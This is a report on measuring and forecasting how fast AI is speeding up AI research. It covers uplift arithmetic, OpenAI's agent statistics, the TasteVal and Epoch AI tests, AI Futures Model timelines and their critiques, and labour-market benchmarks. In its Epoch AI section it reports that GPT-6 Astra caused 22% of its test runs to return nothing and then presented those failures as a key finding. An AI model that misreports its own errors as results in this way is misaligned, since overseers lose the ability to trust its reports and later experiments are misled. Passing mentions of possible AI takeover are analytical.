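Researchers need experiments as well as time. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important, so algorithmic progress depends on the square root of each. If experiments don't speed up, the uplift in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires an uplift of 4 to 9 times.

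Finally, good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Companies used to offset this by hiring more people and buying more chips. When the pace of progress doubles, the easy ideas run out sooner, but hiring continues at about the old rate, so AI has to provide a growing uplift just to hold the new pace. Cotra doesn't give a formula for this, but for example, an uplift of 6.25 that had to grow by 5% a month would reach 10 after about ten months.

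She estimates an uplift of roughly 10, which she calls very uncertain, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12 from internal models. Their reports only modestly support her estimate, because self-reports have far exceeded measured gains before.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. The table shows the uplift needed if algorithmic improvements previously supplied half of overall progress, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

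| Overall progress because of AI | Labour has 70% of the weight | Labour has 50% | Labour has 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as fast | 2.3 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| 1.7 times as fast | 3.5 | 5.8 | 19 |
| 2 times as fast | 4.8 | 9.0 | 39 |

If labour matters less than experiments, staff have to work much faster to produce the same acceleration. A 39-fold uplift would mean doing almost two months of work every working day, which is hard to believe. Someone who thinks experiments are the main bottleneck should therefore doubt that AI has doubled overall progress, or suspect that it has also made experiments more productive.

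Kwa's method needs an uplift of only 3.5 for a doubling, mainly because he doubles the speed of research, while Cotra doubles overall progress, part of which comes from training compute that AI did not speed up. Companies that report a "2x speed-up" need to state which of these they mean.

The same model shows why a large uplift may have a modest effect. With equal weights, staff who work four times as fast double the pace of algorithmic progress, which makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast.

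### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about what its agents do. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

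The definition includes no success rate and no limit on human direction, so agents can meet it and still need a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a research staff member worked. An agent may spend a day on a failed attempt or on work a person would have skipped, so this ratio doesn't mean the company had gained three researchers for each one it employed. Staff were also running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI's computing power had grown as well. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these numbers.

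Some of the more convincing evidence came from office hours that teams held to help researchers fix their experiments. Several teams saw attendance fall, and one of them stopped holding office hours.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October, agents working unaided completed 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). The heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day on agents.

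One simple way to estimate how such a success rate might affect the pace of progress is to assume that agents instantly complete a given share of all research work and staff do the rest at their old speed. The other columns use Cotra's equal weights.

| Work that AI completes unaided | Uplift | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 1.30 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| 46% | 1.85 | 1.36 | 1.18 |
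| 90% | 10 | 3.2 | 2.1 |

On these assumptions, doubling AI's share of the work from 23% to 46% raises the overall pace from 1.07 to 1.18 times the rate without AI. A tenfold speedup would require AI to do more than 90% of the work, far more than OpenAI's agents were doing in October.

OpenAI's data doesn't refute Cotra's estimate, though. It comes from a different company, and an agent that finishes a task after two hints can still save most of a researcher's day. Agents can also run experiments that nobody would have had time for. But the calculation could also give too high a figure, because it leaves out the time staff spend writing instructions and checking results. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so 46% overstates how much of the whole job AI can do if they keep the hardest work for themselves, and the rise from 23% understates the progress if they give agents harder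 tasks as the agents improve.

### Choosing experiments

OpenAI's staff delegate planning less than any other part of research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one component of planning: deciding what experiment to run next on a fixed problem and what to conclude from the result.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight AI research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and defending a model against hostile prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent runs it on a single graphics processor and reports back, so the tested model's coding skill has little effect on the result. The model can use up to 40 hours of processor time. They also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions without AI advice. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

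If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about one-thirtieth as much per run as the experts did. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final result has not accelerated in the same way. Measured against the experts' final scores, and ignoring how much processor time the models used, it doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The acceleration therefore comes mostly from newer models reaching a good answer sooner. Which trend matters more depends on what limits a company's research. Faster searching helps a lot if the company has plenty of promising ideas but too few chips to test them, and less if it needs ideas that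 nobody has had yet.

Better choice of experiments would also change Cotra's calculation, which assumes that experiments don't become more productive. If a multiplier of 2.3 applied to all of a company's research, the uplift needed to triple algorithmic progress would fall from 9 to about 4 (9 ÷ 2.3). Applying the multiplier that widely is generous, because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, which decisions about months-long training runs lack.

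Choosing an approach seems to be harder for AI than improving one. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals from AI agents with the papers that human researchers in the same fields later wrote. The agents often matched the papers on the problem and the reasons for studying it, but much less often on the concrete method and plan. Even when they generated up to 17 times as many proposals, they remained well below the human level. The test scores resemblance to human work, so a good idea that no person had pursued would get no credit. TasteVal scores what happened in the experiments, so it is better evidence on the narrower question.

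### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, tested models on tasks its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Staff graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

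Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A mistake like this can be worse than an unfinished task because it can mislead the next experiment if nobody notices it.

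The November round covered newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

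This is strong evidence that AI can't yet replace a researcher, but weaker evidence against a large speedup. Someone who gets a draft that meets 82% of the requirements and fixes it in an hour may save most of a week. Epoch AI also doesn't train frontier models, and a company that does can use unreleased ones. Like other all-or-nothing tests, the employee standard doesn't show partial improvement, such as a rise from 65% to 82%. AI has already met the standard on one task, basic chart-making. Epoch AI removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now use AI for part of that work.

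### How early the warning comes

At Anthropic, code output per person rose well before anyone confirmed that overall progress had doubled. Kwa reports that it was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. In April, Anthropic still described AI's effect as "well short of" a sustained doubling of progress. In the autumn, METR estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 2.

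Much of that apparent lead time of six months to a year was a delay in measurement. METR's figure of 1.9 covers the whole period since October 2025, so progress had probably started to speed up while Anthropic was reporting a much smaller effect. Measuring a change in the rate of progress takes several new models, which arrive over months. If progress doubles in speed and confirming this takes six months, a year's worth of progress at the old rate will have happened by then.

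Few people turned the early signs into good forecasts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with less and less human help. METR's results did not surprise Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic and OpenAI had been openly describing the same trend for some time.

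The code figures give a government reason to start collecting better data, but if it measured an acceleration, it would have reason to act without waiting for more. How much time it would then have before AGI depends on whether faster AI research speeds up the research further. A company can see all four quantities earlier, so it can prepare sooner if it is willing to act on estimates as rough as METR's.

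### What outsiders can check

Jaffe and Sherburn tested released models, as did Epoch AI. Anyone can do this, but companies do their research with models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that there was a single jump in 2026 and no lasting change in the rate of progress, but this argument fails once the internal models are included.

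Company summaries can also leave out important uncertainty. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version expressed more uncertainty. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

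The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these measurements, so the public statement may well have been true. But readers would have concluded from it that a doubling was still some way off.

| Quantity | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Only totals that the company chooses to publish |
| Research tasks completed unaided | Similar tasks with released models, but not the company's own tasks |
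| Uplift | Staff surveys and rough calculations from code output |
| AI-driven acceleration | Trends in released models, plus whatever an evaluator with internal access may publish |

More access to AI companies' internal data would help evaluators most in measuring acceleration. They need the scores of unreleased models and the dates those models became available, along with records of training compute and staff numbers to rule out other causes of acceleration. Anthropic gave METR much of this voluntarily and could decline next time. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. OpenAI has called for a law requiring AI companies, itself included, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

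## Models that turn milestones into dates

A time horizon of three hours or an uplift of 2 doesn't give a date for anything by itself. To get a date, forecasters usually build a model in four steps:

1. Choose the level that AI must reach.
2. Extend the current trend until it reaches that level.
3. Add feedback, since AI that does more of the research may speed up the trend.
4. Repeat the calculation many times with different plausible inputs, to get a probability distribution instead of a single date.

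The AI Futures Project has published a very simple model that uses only the first two steps. It forecasts when AI will reach Automated Coder, the milestone at which AI becomes more valuable to a leading AI company than its human software engineers. The model assumes that coding uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting 1 leaves only the gain.

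In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift needed for Automated Coder at 20. The gain (uplift minus 1) therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how changing one input moves the date.

| Input changed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Current uplift is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported | September 2027 |
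| Current uplift is 1.2, the top of the range in METR's second trial | May 2029 |
| Gain doubles every 3.6 months, as in Anthropic's staff surveys | November 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 8 months | June 2029 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

Disagreement about how much AI helps programmers *today* can therefore move the date by 20 months.

### From brains to benchmarks

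Earlier models took the required level from biology. In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train the human brain. She counted better algorithms as extra computing power, and the combined measure is called effective compute. Her median was 2050 for AI with at least as big an impact as the Industrial Revolution. The AI forecasting researcher Tom Davidson later kept the brain-based requirement but added the effect of AI on research, and his model gave 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he expected, and with newer data his model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Forecasters can now also extrapolate AI's performance on real tasks instead of comparing it with the brain. Cotra did this in January 2026, forecasting that the 50% time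 horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model is the best-known model of this newer kind. The group released it in December 2025 to replace the models behind *AI 2027*. It has five main milestones.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
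| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would sooner rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | AI leads the company's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of mental work |
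| Artificial superintelligence | AI leads the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

In the model's first stage, AI automates coding. Researchers can then set up experiments faster, which leads to better algorithms, more effective compute and more capable AI. This feedback weakens as the company runs short of computing power for experiments.

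In the second stage, AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends at the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone. How long the stage lasts depends on how good AI's research taste is when coding is automated, and how quickly it improves after that.

In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable, but good ideas also get harder to find. If the first doubling of research uplift takes six months, five doublings take 45 months when each takes 20% longer than the one before, or 17 months when each takes 30% less time. Counting only improvements in taste, the December version's median was the slower case, but doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. Growth in computing power speeds up both cases.

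The model measures AI research in detail but converts it into general ability only very roughly, so its dates for TED-AI and superintelligence deserve less trust than its dates for Automated Coder.

### Three ways to set the requirement

The group needs to know how much effective compute Automated Coder requires. It can estimate this by extrapolating time horizon, coding uplift or revenue.

For the original version, the group extended METR's time horizon trend at 80% success and guessed how long the horizon would have to be for Automated Coder. The result depends heavily on whether growth is exponential, with every doubling taking the same time, or superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last. In December, Kokotajlo found that switching to exponential growth delayed his date for Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of recent years, exponential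 growth gave 2030. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa calculates that this assumption alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

A forecast date can also be off because test tasks differ from real work. Naam estimated that horizons were 33 times as long on METR's measure as on OpenAI's own work. If a forecaster chose the required horizon with ordinary company work in mind, correcting for that gap would add about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months.

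In August, the group made coding uplift its preferred measure. The level of uplift that corresponds to Automated Coder is less uncertain than the corresponding time horizon, and uplift's growth looks closer to exponential. But nobody has good measurements of uplift, while METR can at least measure time horizons.

The revenue method starts from the observation that the leading AI developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. The group extends this relationship and guesses how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it can also rise because a company uses more of its chips to serve customers or earns a higher margin, neither of which makes AI better at coding.

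All three methods gave similar dates in August. Kokotajlo described this agreement as independent and became slightly more confident. But the methods share a model of how AI speeds up research, and the same people chose the inputs. The group did its best not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledges that it may have been biased towards its existing views. Lifland and colleagues also disclose that Eli Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if three separate teams had reached similar dates.

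Kwa's own model avoids time horizons and has 8 inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. The share of research tasks that AI can do, *f*, rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. People do the remaining tasks, so AI multiplies their output by

1 / (1 − *f*)

In Kwa's model, output doubles when AI can do half the tasks and rises a hundredfold when it can do 99%. His median date for 99% automation is 2032. That date depends most on how quickly good ideas get harder to find, and on how much effective compute must grow to raise the share of tasks AI can do from 50% to 73%. He estimates that this takes about 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute.

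Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. This is some evidence that the AI Futures Model's early dates don't depend entirely on its more unusual assumptions. But Kwa spent only about 15 hours on his model, borrowed some of its inputs from other models, and couldn't usefully test it on past data because AI automated very little research before 2025.

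### The 2025 critique

In the earlier model behind *AI 2027*, assuming superexponential rather than exponential growth also brought the date forward, by about 20 months. In June 2025, a pseudonymous critic argued that this assumption had little evidence behind it and too much influence on the forecast.

A model in which each doubling of the time horizon takes a fixed percentage less time than the last can give an early date almost regardless of how capable AI is now. For example, if the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take at most 50 months (5 ÷ 0.1), no matter how many there are. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in just over four years, whether it starts at one minute or one hour.

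The group replied that AI should eventually be able to do tasks of any length, so the trend must bend upwards at some point. It thought the case was much stronger for very long tasks, because going from 100-year projects to 1,000-year ones probably requires little new skill, while going from one day to ten may require a lot. It therefore tried a version in which the doublings start to get faster only later. This is a good argument for an eventual speed-up, but it doesn't show that the speed-up will begin before AI can replace programmers.

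The critic also objected to how the model estimated how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. The group initially thought the estimates looked reasonable, but by December it had found a bug in that part of the model and realised that the model ignored diminishing returns to research.

The corrections moved the median-input forecast for a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than Automated Coder, from January 2027 to December 2031. They affected the forecast more than AI developments in the meantime did. About two of the five years came from lowering the model's assumed effect of AI on research before the milestone. Assuming slower growth in computing power and staff, accounting for the computing power needed to run experiments, and updating estimates of other inputs each added about a year.

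### The revisions of 2026

The forecasts then moved earlier three times in a year.

| Update | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April | Automated Coder: Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, and a shorter required horizon for Kokotajlo |
| August | Automated Coder: Kokotajlo's median is November 2027, Lifland's January 2030 | New estimates from uplift and revenue |
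| November | Superhuman AI Researcher: all authors think it likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

Part of Kokotajlo's April change came from cutting the required 80% horizon from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time of four months. New measurements justified the faster doubling time, but the shorter requirement came from his impression of one model, Claude Opus 4.6. Someone who didn't share that impression could accept all the new data and still expect Automated Coder about six months later than he did. Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave some weight to AI company researchers who kept predicting automated research even sooner.

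In August, the group clarified that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its documents had previously implied that the forecasts allowed for delays from other causes, such as government intervention, but some of the authors had assumed no such delays. Comparisons with the group's earlier medians are therefore slightly unreliable.

The August forecasts also spanned a wide range of dates around their medians. Lifland's 80% range for Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model was overconfident, so he lowered its probability of Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

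### Why all the authors moved to 2027

METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before was the biggest reason for the November update. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone from this and other evidence.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how the method treats uncertainty |
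| Extend staff's own reports of uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | December 2027 using staff reports, July 2027 if automation had no meaningful effect a year earlier |
| Davidson's simple model of AI improving AI | Some time in 2027, if better software alone can keep progress accelerating |
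| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | Median February 2027 |

The first few methods extend recent trends and assume that further automation won't speed them up, so their dates could be too late. But several methods rely on the same surge of progress at Anthropic, and two use staff-reported figures that may be far too high. If the surge was temporary or the figures were too high, several of the dates would move later together.

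February 2027 is the earliest date and the hardest to trust. To get it, the group ran the existing model and kept only the simulations in which AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. In most of those simulations, AI already had strong research taste by September, typically matching a median human researcher's. The evidence for this is mixed, since AI did well at choosing experiments in TasteVal but much less well on Epoch AI's own research tasks.

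When the group also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because AI's effect had grown more slowly than in a typical simulation that passed the first filter.

### The forecast that gave it less than 4%

In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November.

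Discarding the other 960 is the right way to update if the model is basically sound and only its inputs were uncertain. If the model has a structural error, those that remain may match the new evidence for the wrong reasons, and their forecasts for 2027 could be badly wrong.

The group tried changing both the model's inputs and its structure but couldn't reach a firm explanation. One of its main candidates is that the model underestimated how much AI speeds up coding as it nears Automated Coder, and so predicted too little acceleration before that milestone. If so, the group's 2025 corrections, which deliberately reduced AI's effect on research at this stage, may have made the estimate of that effect less accurate. The critic could still have been right about the old model's errors.

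The model's starting rate of progress may also have been too low. In August it used a current rate of 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, METR found that the yearly gain on Anthropic's internal version of the index had risen from about 15 points to about 29. The two indices aren't identical, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

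The model's error may be smaller than it seems, because the 1.7 is uncertain. METR thought a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 was plausible. If AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, AI alone would account for a speed-up of 1.24 to 2.6. At the low end, the August model would need only a modest correction.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suspects that computing power for experiments explains more of the acceleration than METR guessed. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli calculates that doubling the usual growth in computing power for experiments would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI gave researchers no extra help.

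Tadepalli also doubts that AI speeds up researchers enough to explain the acceleration on its own. By his calculation, if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of them than give up its best models. OpenAI's median researcher would give up only 40% of the team's headcount to use the company's latest models instead of GPT-5.2, which Tadepalli converts into an uplift of about 1.3. The uplift over having no AI would be higher, because this comparison leaves out what researchers had already gained from GPT-5.2. Even so, the figure makes a sevenfold uplift hard to believe, at least at OpenAI.

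### Superhuman research and superintelligence

The November update also gives a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. An AI could be the world's best machine-learning researcher and still lack the data to become an excellent surgeon, diplomat or factory manager. People who expect a long delay between automated research and superintelligence usually expect it because of this problem, and faster progress at Anthropic gives them little reason to change their minds.

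Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a similar distinction. He now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner, but has become only moderately more confident that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. For progress to accelerate, better AI must provide more research labour, that labour must produce more research despite limited computing power, and that research must produce better AI. Davidson thinks recent progress provides strong evidence about the first of these steps and rules out the most pessimistic views about the second, although a shortage of computing power could still slow research later.

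Forecasters can therefore move their dates for two milestones in opposite directions. One forecaster who commented on Kokotajlo and colleagues' April update expected Automated Coder earlier than Lifland did, but TED-AI later. The forecaster added that these views weren't very stable.

Headlines often omit these differences. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Neither view directly confirms or contradicts a forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. An AI might take control without being superintelligent, and a company could automate its research in 2027 but still need years to build AI that surpasses experts in every field.

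### Planning with medians that move

In August, Lifland's median for Automated Coder was January 2030. Less than three months later, he thought Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone in the model, would probably arrive in 2027. A planner who had treated January 2030 as a deadline would have needed a new plan.

Good forecasters should make large revisions when they get strong evidence, and METR's assessment included internal data that outsiders had never seen. Planners can't assume that the next revision will move the dates earlier again, since the largest change in 2025 moved them several years later.

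How much a revision should change a reader's forecast depends on what caused it. New measurements give everyone a reason to update, while a changed guess about the required level matters only to people who find the guess convincing. Fixing a mistake in the model should also make its users more cautious, because the model may contain others. Lifland showed this caution in December 2025, when he moved the model's median later by about a year and a half, mainly to allow for unknown errors and shortages of training data.

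The planner also has to decide how much weight to give any one group's forecast. The funder choosing between two safety programmes should switch to the quick one if AGI is more than 60% likely by the end of 2030. Suppose the funder reads the AI Futures Project's November update as implying a 90% chance, and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel as implying 5%. Equal weights give 47.5%, so the funder should keep the slow programme, and switch only if the AI Futures Project gets more than about 65% of the weight.

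The November dates also assume no deliberate slowdown. If the funder sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would delay AGI past 2030, the 90% falls to 72%. The funder would then have to give the AI Futures Project about 82% of the weight to change the choice.

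## Adoption, paid work and jobs as milestones

Sarma and colleagues recommend matching the evidence to the decision. Safety and security measures should follow what AI can do and whether that changes the risk, for example by giving attackers an advantage over defenders. A government therefore needs to know how well a model can break into computer networks when deciding how closely to guard it. Workforce policy can follow effects in the labour market, such as lost jobs and higher productivity, so a government deciding how much to spend on retraining needs to know what employers do with AI.

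One person can do harm with a dangerous capability as soon as it exists, while jobs change only when many employers reorganise their work. AI companies' revenue, which has grown faster than most forecasters expected, shows that customers are paying for AI, but not whether they use it to replace their staff or assist them.

### Does adoption set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, because adoption is slower than invention. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their joint work, describes four stages:

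1. Researchers develop a new method or ability, such as large language models.
2. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor.
3. Early adopters start to use the products, for example to make simple apps.
4. Organisations, laws and habits adapt.

Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model speeds up only the first. A hospital with AI that reads scans better than its doctors do would still have to connect the AI to its records, settle who is liable for mistakes and retrain its staff. Narayanan also points out that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful.

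Slow adoption could hold back AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to come from feedback between research and real-world use, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation.

A technology's effects are also hard to predict from its abilities. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion to the original essay, notes that AI companions took most observers by surprise, while the election manipulation many had predicted did not appear. Even if a ministry knew exactly what AI could do in 2030, it might prepare for the wrong problem.

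The main reply is that AI companies avoid most of these delays when they use their own models. Their researchers don't have to wait for a finished product, a purchasing decision or a regulator, and a failed experiment usually harms nobody. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. If AI speeds up research enough, a company could build superintelligence before any warning appeared in employment figures. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens adds that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is not much like earlier technologies.

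Slow adoption so far is weak evidence for either side, because both expected it. The performance of new models at work that AI companies don't do themselves would be more informative. If AI has to learn from use in the outside world, models should keep improving at programming but lag in fields such as architecture until businesses there have used them for years. If development inside the company is enough, new models should do well in those fields at release.

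How long employers take to reorganise once AI can do a job well and cheaply also matters. A delay of ten years would support Narayanan and Kapoor, while a delay of only one or two would count strongly against them.

### What economists expect from rapid progress

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants estimated how likely AI in 2030 was to match each of several scenarios. In the moderate scenario, AI can run research laboratories with some human help and complete coding tasks that take a person five days. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every software engineer and runs businesses as well as a highly competent chief executive. It also controls robots that do nearly all household and industrial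 tasks faster than people.

On average, economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They also forecast the US economy twice, first using their own beliefs about AI progress and then assuming the rapid scenario. The table gives their median forecasts and the size of the economy those growth rates would produce.

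| Measure | Own beliefs about AI | Rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Size of the economy in 2050 | $43.7 trillion | $54.7 trillion |
| Adults working or seeking work in 2050 (62.6% in 2025) | 58% | 55% |

The extra percentage point of growth would make the economy 25% larger by 2050. But growth of 3.5% has a precedent, since the United States averaged more than that from 1992 to 2001. Economists attributed about half of the fall in labor force participation in the rapid scenario, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that even with slow AI progress, their median forecast for participation in 2050 was 59.2%.

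The ranges around these medians are wide. In the rapid scenario, the economists' 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%, and their range for participation from 45.5% to 61%. Learning that the rapid scenario had arrived would raise the median growth forecast by one percentage point, but the range would still be six points wide. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will progress. Tracking capabilities can't settle that disagreement, so a finance ministry would learn more from tracking output and staffing at businesses that adopt AI early.

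The forecasts for the rapid scenario seem low for a world in which machines do almost everything better than people. Economists pointed to shortages of energy and chips, the years it takes to build power plants and factories, and the long delays before earlier technologies raised productivity. Some of the most optimistic participants expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these limits. The 14% may be out of date. By November 2026, AI could finish some software tasks that take a person a working week, so part of the moderate scenario for 2030 had arrived about three years early.

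The survey also covered six policies. Retraining for workers who lose their jobs had the most support among economists (71.8%). In the rapid scenario, they expected it to raise labor force participation in 2030 by one percentage point, or about 2.76 million people. They also expected participation to fall by 3.5 points by then, so retraining would offset less than a third of the fall. They gave it only a 10% chance of becoming law.

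Economists thought a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would lower participation by two points, and 37.4% of them supported it. Among the public, 57.1% supported guaranteeing a job to anyone who wants one, compared with 13.7% of economists.

### Can AI do work that clients pay for?

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on freelance projects, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Its 240 projects came from professionals on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The score is the percentage of projects that pass.

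| AI system | Projects that pass |
|---|---|
| Best system when the test came out | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5, best score by July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

The scores up to July come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports the last three scores, which come from Anthropic's published comparisons. With so few projects, the half-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 is not meaningful, but the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is far too large to be chance.

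Fable 5.2 reached its score without years of use by architects and animators, which is some evidence against the view that AI must spread through a field before it can do well there. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Anthropic may have learned from how customers used earlier models.

A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of jobs, because the test leaves out physical work, projects that involve talking to clients and work whose results take a long time to judge. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness. But they think the tasks are too self-contained for even a high score to show that AI can take over a whole profession.

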